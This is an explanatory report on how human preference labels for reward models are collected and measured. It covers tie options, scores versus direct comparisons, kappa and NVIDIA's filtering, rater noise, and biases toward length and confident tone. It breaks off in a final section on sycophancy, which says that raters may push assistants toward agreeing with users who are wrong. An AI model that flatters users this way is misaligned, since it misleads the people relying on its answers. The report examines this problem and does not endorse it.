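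Liu and colleagues prove that a finer set of options never gives a reward model more room to fit random noise than two options do. They assume that labels average out to the true share of people who prefer Response 1, whichever options the raters have.

Liu and colleagues simulated the labels for their experiments by taking an existing reward model's probability that one response was better and converting it into labels with two, three or five options. They then trained two small reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is already known.

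| Labels used in training | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options (forced choice) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options (with a tie) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option gave most of the improvement, and going from three options to five added less than one percentage point. But the baseline was a forced choice with only two options. A tie option would probably add less to NVIDIA's forced choice, which has six options, because a rater who sees almost no difference can already choose "slightly better".

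In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. On new pairs from the same dataset, the Gemma model's accuracy rose from 93.6% with no ties to 95.3% when half the pairs were ties. On RewardBench, it rose from 83.2% with no ties to 84.9% when a quarter of the pairs were ties, then fell to 82.8% when half were. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can satisfy every tie label by giving all responses the same reward.

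These results support keeping sincere ties in the training data. But simulated raters make no effort, so the results don't address NVIDIA's worry that people will call a tie to avoid the effort of choosing. Testing that would mean giving the same pairs to two groups of human raters, only one of which can call a tie, and checking whether that group misses differences that the other finds.

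## Do separate scores and direct comparisons give the same answer?

NVIDIA's raters compared two responses right after scoring them, so their scores and preferences were likely to match. A harder test is to have one group of people score responses one at a time and another group compare them. The two methods then often give different answers about a particular pair, but they agree much better on averages, such as which of two models is better overall.

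### Scores and comparisons from different people

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with Alpaca-7B, a small open model of that year. Alpaca wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions, and the researchers picked 500 pairs at random for people to judge. Of the 26 workers they recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 13 scored single responses from 1 to 7 and 13 compared pairs. Those comparing pairs could call them equal, but the form asked them to do so sparingly. Both groups had the same criteria: accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and their own judgment. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three.

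GPT-3.5 also scored responses separately and compared them directly, on about 42,000 pairs. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order.

Bansal and colleagues then converted the scores into preferences, counting equal scores as a tie. These preferences disagreed with the direct comparisons in 59.4% of the human pairs and 58% of the GPT-3.5 pairs. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures, but its results tables give them this way round.)

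Both figures treat a tie against a winner as a disagreement. The full results separate those cases from outright reversals.

| Result for the pair | Human raters | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer from both methods | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie on scores, winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner on scores, tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involves a tie, and only about one human pair in seven was a reversal. The disagreement is milder than "59.4%" suggests, but the two methods still matched poorly. When both produced a winner, it was the same response in 66% of the human pairs and 62% of the GPT-3.5 pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. With ties included, unrelated scores and comparisons would have matched in about 33% of the human pairs and 38% of the GPT-3.5 pairs, given how often each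 answer came up.

Human raters' scores produced ties in 40.8% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for their direct comparisons. About 80% of responses scored above 4 out of 7, so most shared the top three points on the scale. Bansal and colleagues also appear to have rounded each response's average score to a whole number, as they do in their worked examples. If so, a response with scores of 5, 5 and 6 would tie with one scored 5, 5 and 4.

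Some of the mismatch arises because raters disagree even when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the method produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. However, the 63.1% comes from two groups of three, whose combined answers should be steadier than one person's, so I would expect higher agreement if the methods measured the same thing.

 

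People don't always make the same choice twice either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared the same two responses in two sessions and preferred the same one both times in 68% of 75 cases.

The mismatch appeared across different sets of raters and in both GPT models. The human disagreement rate varied little depending on which three of the four workers were counted, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4's scores and comparisons disagreed in 50% of pairs, less often than GPT-3.5's.

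### Why the answers differ

The two methods tend to disagree more often when the responses are close in quality. Among pairs where human raters scored one response higher, the average score gap was 1.58 points when the direct comparison favored the same response and 1.28 when it favored the other. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models that compared essays people had graded from 1 to 6. The models changed their verdicts after the essays swapped places mostly when the grades were similar, although every model also did so on some pairs with grades far apart.

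Bansal and colleagues offer a more specific explanation in their abstract, saying that raters give denser responses higher scores but prefer accuracy when they compare responses directly. Most of their own examples suggest the opposite.

Separate scores and direct comparisons favored different responses to one instruction. It asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named two people once each. Neither response contained a blank. Response 1 was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges, and Response 2 was a rambling story about two people and an orange. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the story, and one of those two found the short question "kind of boring". The people who scored each response separately listed the rules that the story broke, and gave the story a 2 and the short question a 4.

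The same thing happened with two answers to a question about the video game series Age of Empires. Response 2 copied the passage supplied with the question and broke off mid-sentence. All three people who compared the answers directly preferred it because it had more detail. But it lost 5 to 4 on the separate scores, and one scorer gave it a 2 for merely copying.

In the third published example of a conflict, two of three raters preferred Response 1 in the comparison, one of them because Response 2 gave away part of the answer, but Response 2 scored higher, 7 to 6. This fits the claim about accuracy, but density can't explain it because both responses were single-sentence questions of similar length. The wider data don't support a preference for length either. In the human comparisons, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and longer responses did not get higher scores.

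The written reasons suggest another explanation. People scoring a single response mostly checked it against the instruction, while people comparing two responses looked for differences between them. A story can seem livelier than a dull question even if it breaks more rules. Three examples chosen by the researchers can't show how common this is, but the two methods agreed when one response was plainly wrong. When the instruction asked for Manchester United's record goalscorer, one response named Wayne Rooney and the other gave an invented name, "Sir Ralph Chapman". They scored 7 and 1, and all three people who compared them chose Rooney.

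Seeing both responses together may affect raters' judgments as much as being asked to choose between them. Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for both responses in a pair at the same time. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those from separate scoring in 58% of 500 pairs, even though both methods used scores. Some of that disagreement is random variation, but it is hard to tell how much without a repeat of the separate scoring.

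### Why NVIDIA's labels matched more closely

In HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, the difference between two responses' scores had a correlation of about 0.90 with raters' preferences between them. One reason is that the same people gave the scores and the preferences while looking at both responses.

NVIDIA also removed much of the disagreement before measuring the correlation. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop the pair. This rule removed about 10% of pairs, presumably including many where scores and comparisons would have conflicted.

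NVIDIA's responses probably also differed more in quality, because they came from models of different strengths, whereas Bansal and colleagues took all five responses to each instruction from one model. A correlation also gives credit for near misses, unlike an exact match. But NVIDIA's labels matched better even on a more comparable measure. In about 20% of its pairs, one method produced a winner and the other did not, compared with 45% of the human pairs in the Alpaca study.

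NVIDIA's result is therefore good evidence that raters are consistent within one sitting, but much weaker evidence about whether scores collected on their own can replace comparisons. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that preferences computed from scores were a relatively poor substitute for direct preferences in training.

Scores and comparisons collected separately can still match well when the responses come from different systems. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) tested AI caregivers, using a language model to score their replies and people to compare them. Each of the 400 pairs contained one reply from a newly trained system and one from an existing system. The preference implied by the model's scores matched the majority of three human votes in 81.3% of pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement was about twice as high as in the Alpaca study, even though the judge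 changed as well as the method.

### Evaluations that favour their own kind of label

Bansal and colleagues next asked whether the choice of method affects which trained model looks better. They used best-of-n selection with n set to 64. An assistant writes 64 responses to a prompt, a reward model gives each one a number, and the user gets the response with the highest number. The assistant doesn't change.

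They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose among Alpaca's responses to 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen responses against DaVinci-003's, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by scoring each separately. A tie counted as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca response.

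| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Separate scores | +5.0 | +4.3 |

In direct comparisons, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the score-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a reward model does better when responses are judged with the same kind of label it was trained on. The human comparisons support this, but the human scores put the two models about level. The score-trained model's lead of 0.7 points in the scores is too small to mean much, since a win rate measured on 553 instructions has a margin of error of up to about 4 points.

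The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model, RoBERTa-Large. The score-trained version led 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 gave scores and trailed 43.9% to 47.3% when it made comparisons. To check whether the training method was responsible, the researchers converted the scores into preferences and trained both reward models the same way. The score-based model still led 46% to 42% on scores and trailed 45% to 47.3% in comparisons, so the difference seems to come from the labels. But GPT-3.5 also supplied those labels, so a reward model could do well by learning how that one judge scores responses. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected responses instead, the advantage shrank to about one point in each direction.

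A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons could still overestimate the improvement. With the same assistant and instructions, the comparison-trained reward model added 11.2 points when tested with comparisons but 4.3 when tested with scores. Neither figure is the true improvement, and scores aren't a better record of what users want just because scorers saw one response at a time, as users normally do.

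### Closer agreement on averages

Survey researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. In 1980, the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, split its sample to test two ways of asking which qualities people value in children. Some parents ranked 13 qualities by picking the three most and three least desirable, then the best and worst of each three. Others rated each quality's importance on a five-point scale. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports the results for 973 parents.

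On average, ratings and rankings put the qualities in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.966. Honesty came first and "acting like a child should" came last in both. But the methods differed on which qualities the same parents tended to value. Parents who ranked obedience and good manners high tended to rank curiosity and judgment lower, while parents who rated one set high tended to rate the other high too. The report's explanation is that some people rate everything highly, which a ranking doesn't allow.

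The rankings were also more closely related to parents' circumstances. Education, occupation, income, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation in where parents stood between self-direction and conformity when they ranked the qualities, but 27% when they rated them. Alwin and Krosnick used the same survey in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985) and likewise concluded that the methods agree on the overall order but differ in the underlying patterns.

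Some earlier research cited in the survey report found that ratings predicted other measures slightly better than rankings did. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argued for the "superior validity of ratings" in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*. Ranking 13 abstract qualities also differs from choosing between two answers, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to language models.

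The contrast between averages and individual cases seems to carry over. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected about 90,000 human judgments of 30 models in ten Indian languages, with three people judging each item. They compared pairs of responses, with ties allowed, and also scored single responses for language, task quality and invented facts, for a total of up to 5 points. The two leaderboards followed similar trends, with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B at the top of both and Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B at the bottom. A leaderboard averages over many responses, so errors on individual pairs can cancel out. A reward model trains on one pair at a time, so each label doesn't have the same protection from error.

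Averages can also hide differences of opinion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 18,750 scores from 1 to 5 and 12,500 comparisons of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Twenty-five people judged each response or pair, and they often disagreed about which response was better, even when the average scores were similar. If 12 people love one metaphor and 13 love the other, the average scores may be nearly equal, just as they would be if nobody could tell the two apart, so the split is visible only in the individual judgments.

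### When to use each method

Direct comparisons are most useful when the responses are all fairly good and the developer needs to know which is better. They also keep a rater's leniency from affecting the result, because someone who gives every response high marks still has to choose between them. Raters can agree on which response they prefer without agreeing on what a 4 means.

One objection to comparisons is that they can contradict each other. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, most contradictions in language model judges' comparisons were mild ones where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This pattern is reasonable if a judge detects only differences above a certain size.

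Scores are more useful when it matters how good the responses are, not just which is better. In the orange-peeling example, a comparison would record only that the story won, while the scores of 4 and 2 show that neither response was good. Scores also take fewer judgments when a prompt has several responses. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for GPT-3.5's scores and $600 for its comparisons, partly because they ran each comparison twice. The saving may be smaller with people, who have to read every response either way.

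Scoring may also make judges less vulnerable to showy writing. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), language model judges were told to assess only how well responses followed the user's request, but they still favoured assertive, wordy or flattering responses when comparing them. When they scored responses separately, adding one of these features changed their scores much less often, and equally good responses more often received equal scores. Human raters might not behave the same way, although the people who preferred the copied passage about Age of Empires made a similar mistake.

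Raters can also improve their scores by comparing items first. McCarty and Shrum, whose research NVIDIA cites, tested this in two postal surveys in 2000. People who picked their most and least important values before rating all of them spread their ratings out more than people who only gave ratings. Their ratings were also more strongly related to other measures. NVIDIA's raters score the responses before comparing them. Reversing that order might reduce tied scores, but the scores would then depend even more on which other response the rater happened to see.

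## How consistent are raters with each other and with themselves?

Two people who judge the same pair of responses often choose different labels, and the same person may reverse their preference a few days later. But NVIDIA reports high agreement for its preference datasets because it removed the labels that conflicted most before measuring it.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is how often two raters give the same answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected judgments on 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Three experts compared each pair, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025) found agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs of responses from two models.

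These percentages flatter the raters, since people who tossed a coin would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for chance. It is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they do worse than chance. For the research reports, chance agreement is about 50%:

kappa = (0.714 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.43

Ordinary kappa treats a 5 against a 4 as no better than a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. NVIDIA uses the quadratic version, in which the penalty is the square of the distance, so a three-point disagreement costs nine times as much as a one-point disagreement:

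weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of responses that one rater scored i and the other scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two raters' scores were independent. The numerator is therefore the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same response. The denominator is the average squared difference when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other.

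Suppose three raters score four responses from 1 to 5.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Response 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Response 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Response 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A and B give the same score to two responses and differ by one point on the other two, so their average squared difference is 0.5. If every score from A is paired with every score from B, the average squared difference is 3, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.83. A and C also give the same score to two responses, but they differ by three points on Response 4. Their average squared difference is 2.5, compared with 2 when all their scores are paired, so weighted kappa is −0.25. Ordinary kappa is similar for the two pairs of raters, at 0.38 for A and B and 0.33 for A and C.

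Kappa also depends on how spread out the scores are. If nearly every response deserves a 4 or a 5, two scores paired at random rarely differ by much, so even one-point disagreements lower kappa sharply.

### What filtering does to kappa

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels in HelpSteer2-Preference. They call this moderate agreement and conclude that it is hard to get raters to agree on both the direction and the strength of a preference. The table includes only pairs that pass the filter described earlier, which drops a pair if its three closest labels span more than two points. Negative labels favour Response 1.

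| Raters' labels | Three closest | Spread | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | – | Pair dropped for its spread |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33, rounds to 0 | Pair left out of training |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.67, rounds to 2 | Response 2 is better |
| −2, −2, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | Response 2 is much better |

In the last row, two of the five raters preferred Response 1. The rule removes both their labels, and the remaining three labels all indicate the strongest possible preference for Response 2.

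Weighted kappa rose with each round of filtering.

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All raw labels | 0.489 |
| Three closest labels, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average rounds to 0 | 0.878 |

The two higher figures describe the labels that survived, not the raters' ability to agree. Even raters who never read the responses would do well on them. Suppose three raters choose among NVIDIA's six options by rolling a die. Their raw kappa would be about 0. Of the 216 possible combinations of three labels, 60 have a spread of two or less, and weighted kappa among those 60 is about 0.83. Removing the six combinations that average to nearly zero raises it to about 0.86. (If −1 and 1 count as one step apart rather than two, the figures are 0.76 and 0.77.)

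A kappa above 0.8 after this kind of filtering is weak evidence that raters agree, although the comparison between dice and NVIDIA's data isn't exact. Real labels cluster nearer the middle than die rolls do, which lowers kappa. The kappa before filtering and the amount of data NVIDIA had to remove are better evidence of agreement. The spread rule removed about 10% of NVIDIA's pairs, but it would remove 72% if three raters chose their scores by rolling dice.

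Wang and colleagues also note that agreement on preferences, at 0.878, is higher than the 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. NVIDIA had already removed outlying scores, but it had also removed pairs without a clear winner from the preference data. Scores for single responses have no equivalent category, so the higher figure doesn't show that raters agree more on preferences than on scores.

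Filtering can still make sense for training a reward model, because pairs on which the raters' answers cancel out don't show which response is better. But 0.878 is not the chance-corrected agreement a developer can expect from new raters.

### Comparing datasets and vendors

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs and compares it with 0.878 for the older dataset. But the newer figure appears to include pairs with an overall preference of 0, which the older figure excludes. The older dataset's other figure, 0.843, is probably a closer match, which makes the improvement larger. NVIDIA attributes the high agreement to stricter recruitment, better quality control and filtering. More than 6,400 raters took part. They needed software engineering experience to judge coding prompts and a relevant degree to judge science prompts.

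Agreement also seems to depend on the vendor. Raters from Scale AI had kappas of 0.894 to 0.897 on general, science and coding prompts, while raters from Translated had a kappa of 0.857 on prompts in languages other than English. Translated's raters also chose milder strength labels. Milder labels are less spread out, which lowers kappa even if the raters disagree no more than others do.

A rough calculation can separate how much raters disagree from how strongly they express their preferences. When raters use the labels equally often, kappa's denominator is twice the variance of the labels, so the average squared disagreement is about (1 − kappa) × 2 × variance. With the variance taken from each group's overall preferences, the formula gives about 0.83 for Translated's raters and 0.87 for Scale AI's raters on general prompts. So the two groups seem to have disagreed by similar amounts, and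 the difference in kappa comes mostly from how strongly they expressed their preferences. A developer who picks the vendor with the higher kappa might just be picking the one whose raters use stronger labels.

Giving both vendors the same pairs would show whether the raters or the prompts account for the milder preferences.

### When the average overrules the majority

Combining several raters' scores can produce a preference that most of them don't hold. Suppose three raters score two responses from 1 to 5.

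| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 4 | Response 2 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | Response 2 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 1 | Response 1 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.00 | Response 1 |

Two of the three raters prefer Response 2, but Response 1 has the higher average because Rater 3's four-point gap outweighs the other two raters' one-point gaps. Response 2 would win on median score, 4 to 3. If the raters had instead chosen preference strengths of 1, 1 and −3, NVIDIA would have dropped the pair under its rule, because the labels span four points.

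The average may still be right. Rater 3 may have noticed a dangerous error that the others missed, in which case the large gap is useful information. But Rater 3 may also just use the whole scale, while the others rarely give anything but 3s and 4s. We can't tell which from the scores for this one pair.

Averaging scores across people assumes that a point means the same amount of quality to each of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) analyse this assumption in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* using utility theory, the branch of economics that represents preferences as numbers. Giving everyone the same scale doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person might keep all their scores between 0 and 10 while another stays between 90 and 100.

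A common correction is z-scoring, which subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 have averaged 3.5 across all their work with a standard deviation of 0.5, while Rater 3 has averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The three scores for Response 1 become −1, −1 and 1, and those for Response 2 become 1, 1 and −1. Response 2 now has the higher average, which matches the preference of two of the three raters.

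Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that z-scoring doesn't fully solve the problem. It stretches or shrinks a rater's whole scale evenly, so it can't help if the rater sees a bigger difference between 1 and 2 than between 2 and 3. Raters' scores also may not follow the bell curve that would make z-scores comparable. A rater may have a high average because they received better responses rather than because they are lenient, so z-scoring can remove real differences in quality.

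A firmer solution is to fix both ends of the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on Boutilier's 2003 proof that averages across people are meaningful if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, gives them the same numbers, and has preferences that meet some standard conditions. For a translation task, researchers can approach this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation. A request to write a story has no obvious equivalent, because excellent stories can have little in common. Written anchors such as NVIDIA's give all raters the same description of a perfect score, but not an example for each prompt.

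Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that rounding can make average scores rank the worse system higher, even with one perfectly consistent rater whose steps between scores are all equal. Suppose a rater values two texts from system X at 2.0 and 4.0 and two from system Y at 2.1 and 3.1, then rounds each value up to get a score. X has the higher average value (3.0 versus 2.6), but Y gets the higher average score (3.5 versus 3.0).

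| | Private values | Average value | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2.0, 4.0 | 3.0 | 2, 4 | 3.0 |
| System Y | 2.1, 3.1 | 2.6 | 3, 4 | 3.5 |

The rater values X's texts more on average, but Y gets the higher average score. Rounding can cause this reversal only when the true averages are less than one point apart, but developers often compare systems that close. The reversal also requires averaging, because when one rater scores one pair, rounding can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

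Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had people judge stories written by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020. They expected people to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to show no clear preference between human stories and the largest model's. Average scores on a five-point scale matched two of these five expectations. All five held when people instead read samples from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one system over the other. The test isn't decisive, because the expectations were predictions based on model size and earlier research. But the five-point scores also placed human stories significantly below the largest model's, which was surprising for models of that period.

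### Judging the same pair twice

Raters can't agree with each other very reliably if they don't agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested self-agreement by having ten people judge 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. The prompts were questions the participants had asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about the person.

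| First judgment | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 32% includes ties as well as reversals, because participants could also call the responses "about the same". About 18% of judgments in the main study were ties. If people had chosen at random with that tie rate, they would have picked the same side again about 41% of the time, so slight preferences were more stable than chance, but not very stable.

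This test is too small to establish that stronger preferences last better, though that is plausible. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points for slight preferences and 13 for strong ones, and with only ten people, one or two erratic participants could account for much of the difference. The researchers nevertheless considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use. Of the 673 judgments in which a participant preferred one response, they tested their reward model on the 291 with a strong preference. The model's accuracy of 72.8% therefore describes the clearer cases, as does NVIDIA's final kappa.

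Raters can be more consistent with themselves when they judge something other than quality. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they scored a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one, though that is a lenient test. Different raters' scores for overall similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.467. Individual raters seem to have applied fairly stable standards that differed from one person to the next.

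### Careless raters and raters who use AI

Some labels don't reflect the rater's judgment of which response is better. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a contractor who has worked on models for several AI companies and either chooses at random or deliberately picks the worst response. The contractor doubts that this makes much difference, because hundreds of others are rating too.

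Cox also found that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One internal document bars reviewers of contractors' work from using AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. The reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They may not use AI detection software, which the document calls unreliable, or tell contractors what made them suspect AI use. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

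Rules against using language models may catch only the least careful raters. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports New Scientist's interviews with people who train AI, one of whom said it is easy to avoid detection by telling the chatbot not to write in its usual way. The interviews cover training work in general, not just rating, and don't show what share of labels comes from AI. NVIDIA barred raters from using language models for HelpSteer3-Preference, but the ban alone doesn't show how many complied.

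A rater who chooses at random agrees with others only by luck, which lowers kappa. If four or five people judge each pair, NVIDIA's filter will often remove that rater's label. But if two raters give the same pair to the same chatbot, they will probably submit similar answers. This raises kappa, and the filter keeps both labels, even though neither person has judged the responses. Measuring agreement also can't reveal a bias that all the raters share.

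### Noise or differences in taste

HelpSteer3-Preference drops pairs with widely spread labels because the task may have been too subjective or raters may have missed something important. More raters or better training can correct such oversights, but on a subjective task the raters may all have judged properly and disagreed because they want different things.

Pooling judgments works well if disagreement is random noise. If each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time, the majority of three raters will be right 78% of the time, and the majority of 25 will be right 98% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found stable pooled preferences when raters compared ways of placing advertisements in AI responses. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability across halves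 was 0.966 when the advertisements were unlabeled and 0.975 when they were labeled.

Pooling also explains why a model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. If the rest split two to one, a model that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen expert's label about 86% of the time. That is higher than the 71.4% agreement between experts, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound.

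If people have different tastes, adding raters measures the split more precisely but doesn't produce a consensus. With few raters, a split is easy to miss. When a population divides evenly between two responses, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer the same one a quarter of the time, which makes the pair look like a clear win for that response.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments per item to show where raters disagree. On some pairs, the judgments were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The researchers also compared people's average scores with the outputs of language models, reward models and models acting as judges. The correlations were substantially lower on items where raters disagreed most and on responses that people scored about equally. The researchers argue that current training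 methods assume a single shared idea of quality, so a reward model may favour one of two responses that people like equally well.

Some of the drop in correlation is statistical. Responses with similar average scores leave little variation for a model to track, and when individual scores are scattered, their average is a less precise target. Twenty-five people could split evenly because their tastes differ or because they are guessing at random. The best way to tell which is to ask the same people again. If those who preferred a metaphor keep preferring it, the split reflects taste, and if they often switch, it is mostly noise. The small repeat test on personal ChatGPT questions suggests that noise is a substantial part of the disagreement, while the similarity ratings suggest that stable personal standards matter too.

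How much of the disagreement comes from taste rather than inconsistency probably depends on the prompt. Experts comparing research reports agreed most on law and regulation (kappa 0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and least on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Taste may matter more where there are fewer facts to check, but those topics may also be harder to judge consistently.

Developers have reason to handle disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about taste. If raters disagree about an answer that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991, someone should check the date, since even a majority can be wrong. If they disagree about two metaphors for time, the useful result is the share of raters who prefer each one, which is lost if the developer records only the winner. NVIDIA's filters remove pairs with widely spread labels in both cases.

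## What besides helpfulness raises a response's score?

Raters can agree with each other and still make the same mistake. If most of them trust confident answers more than hesitant ones, confident answers will score higher, and adding more raters won't correct this bias.

A shared bias changes a preference only when the two responses differ in the feature raters like. Suppose raters add half a point for a confident tone. The gap between the two scores shifts by half a point if only one response sounds confident, but stays the same if both do. That shift could decide which response ranks higher in many pairs, since the helpfulness scores were equal in about a quarter of the pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference data.

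### Length and formatting

A long answer may deserve a higher score because it covers more of what the user asked, but it can also look more thorough than it is. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that raters look for shortcuts, so they rely more on qualities they notice at once, such as fluency, than on qualities that take work to check, such as factual accuracy. Length and layout are among the easiest qualities to notice, so they may raise scores too.

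A worked example in NVIDIA's guidelines shows how hard it is to separate a good reason from a bias. The prompt asks how photosynthesis works and how light intensity affects it. Response 1 has a numbered list and bullet points, and is about twice as long as Response 2, which is three plain paragraphs. The rater considered both correct and judged Response 1 "slightly better" for its style, formatting and additional facts. The extra facts are a reason to prefer it, and NVIDIA also tells raters to prefer better formatting. But a rater impressed only by its length could have written the same explanation.

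Length seems to have had little overall effect on NVIDIA's helpfulness scores, which correlated only weakly with verbosity. In the human comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, preferred responses were not longer than rejected ones.

A weak correlation doesn't rule out a bias, because useful detail may raise scores while padding lowers them, and the two effects can cancel out. NVIDIA's raters also had rules against needless length, so raters without those rules may score responses differently.

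### Confident tone

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used instructions hidden from the raters to make some responses authoritative and others cautious, or some complex and others simple.

One group of people then scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and complex each response was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

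Raters marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. Raters marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise scores, or good responses may simply seem more assertive. Refusals may also explain part of the correlation. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in an earlier experiment refusals lowered quality scores more than any other error.

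That earlier experiment covered 900 responses and ten types of error. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the prompt lowered the overall score, but by much less than refusals did. In the earlier Berlin Wall example, the polished answer with the wrong year could easily outscore the plain, correct one if raters don't check the date.

One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers who checked the errors had also designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their judgments were not strictly unbiased. Another is that the models all date from 2023 or earlier. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* has since found that language model judges also favour assertive responses when they compare two, so replacing human raters with a model may not solve the problem.

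### Agreement with the user

Raters may encourage sycophancy in assistants by preferring answers that agree with the user, including when the user is wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

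P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

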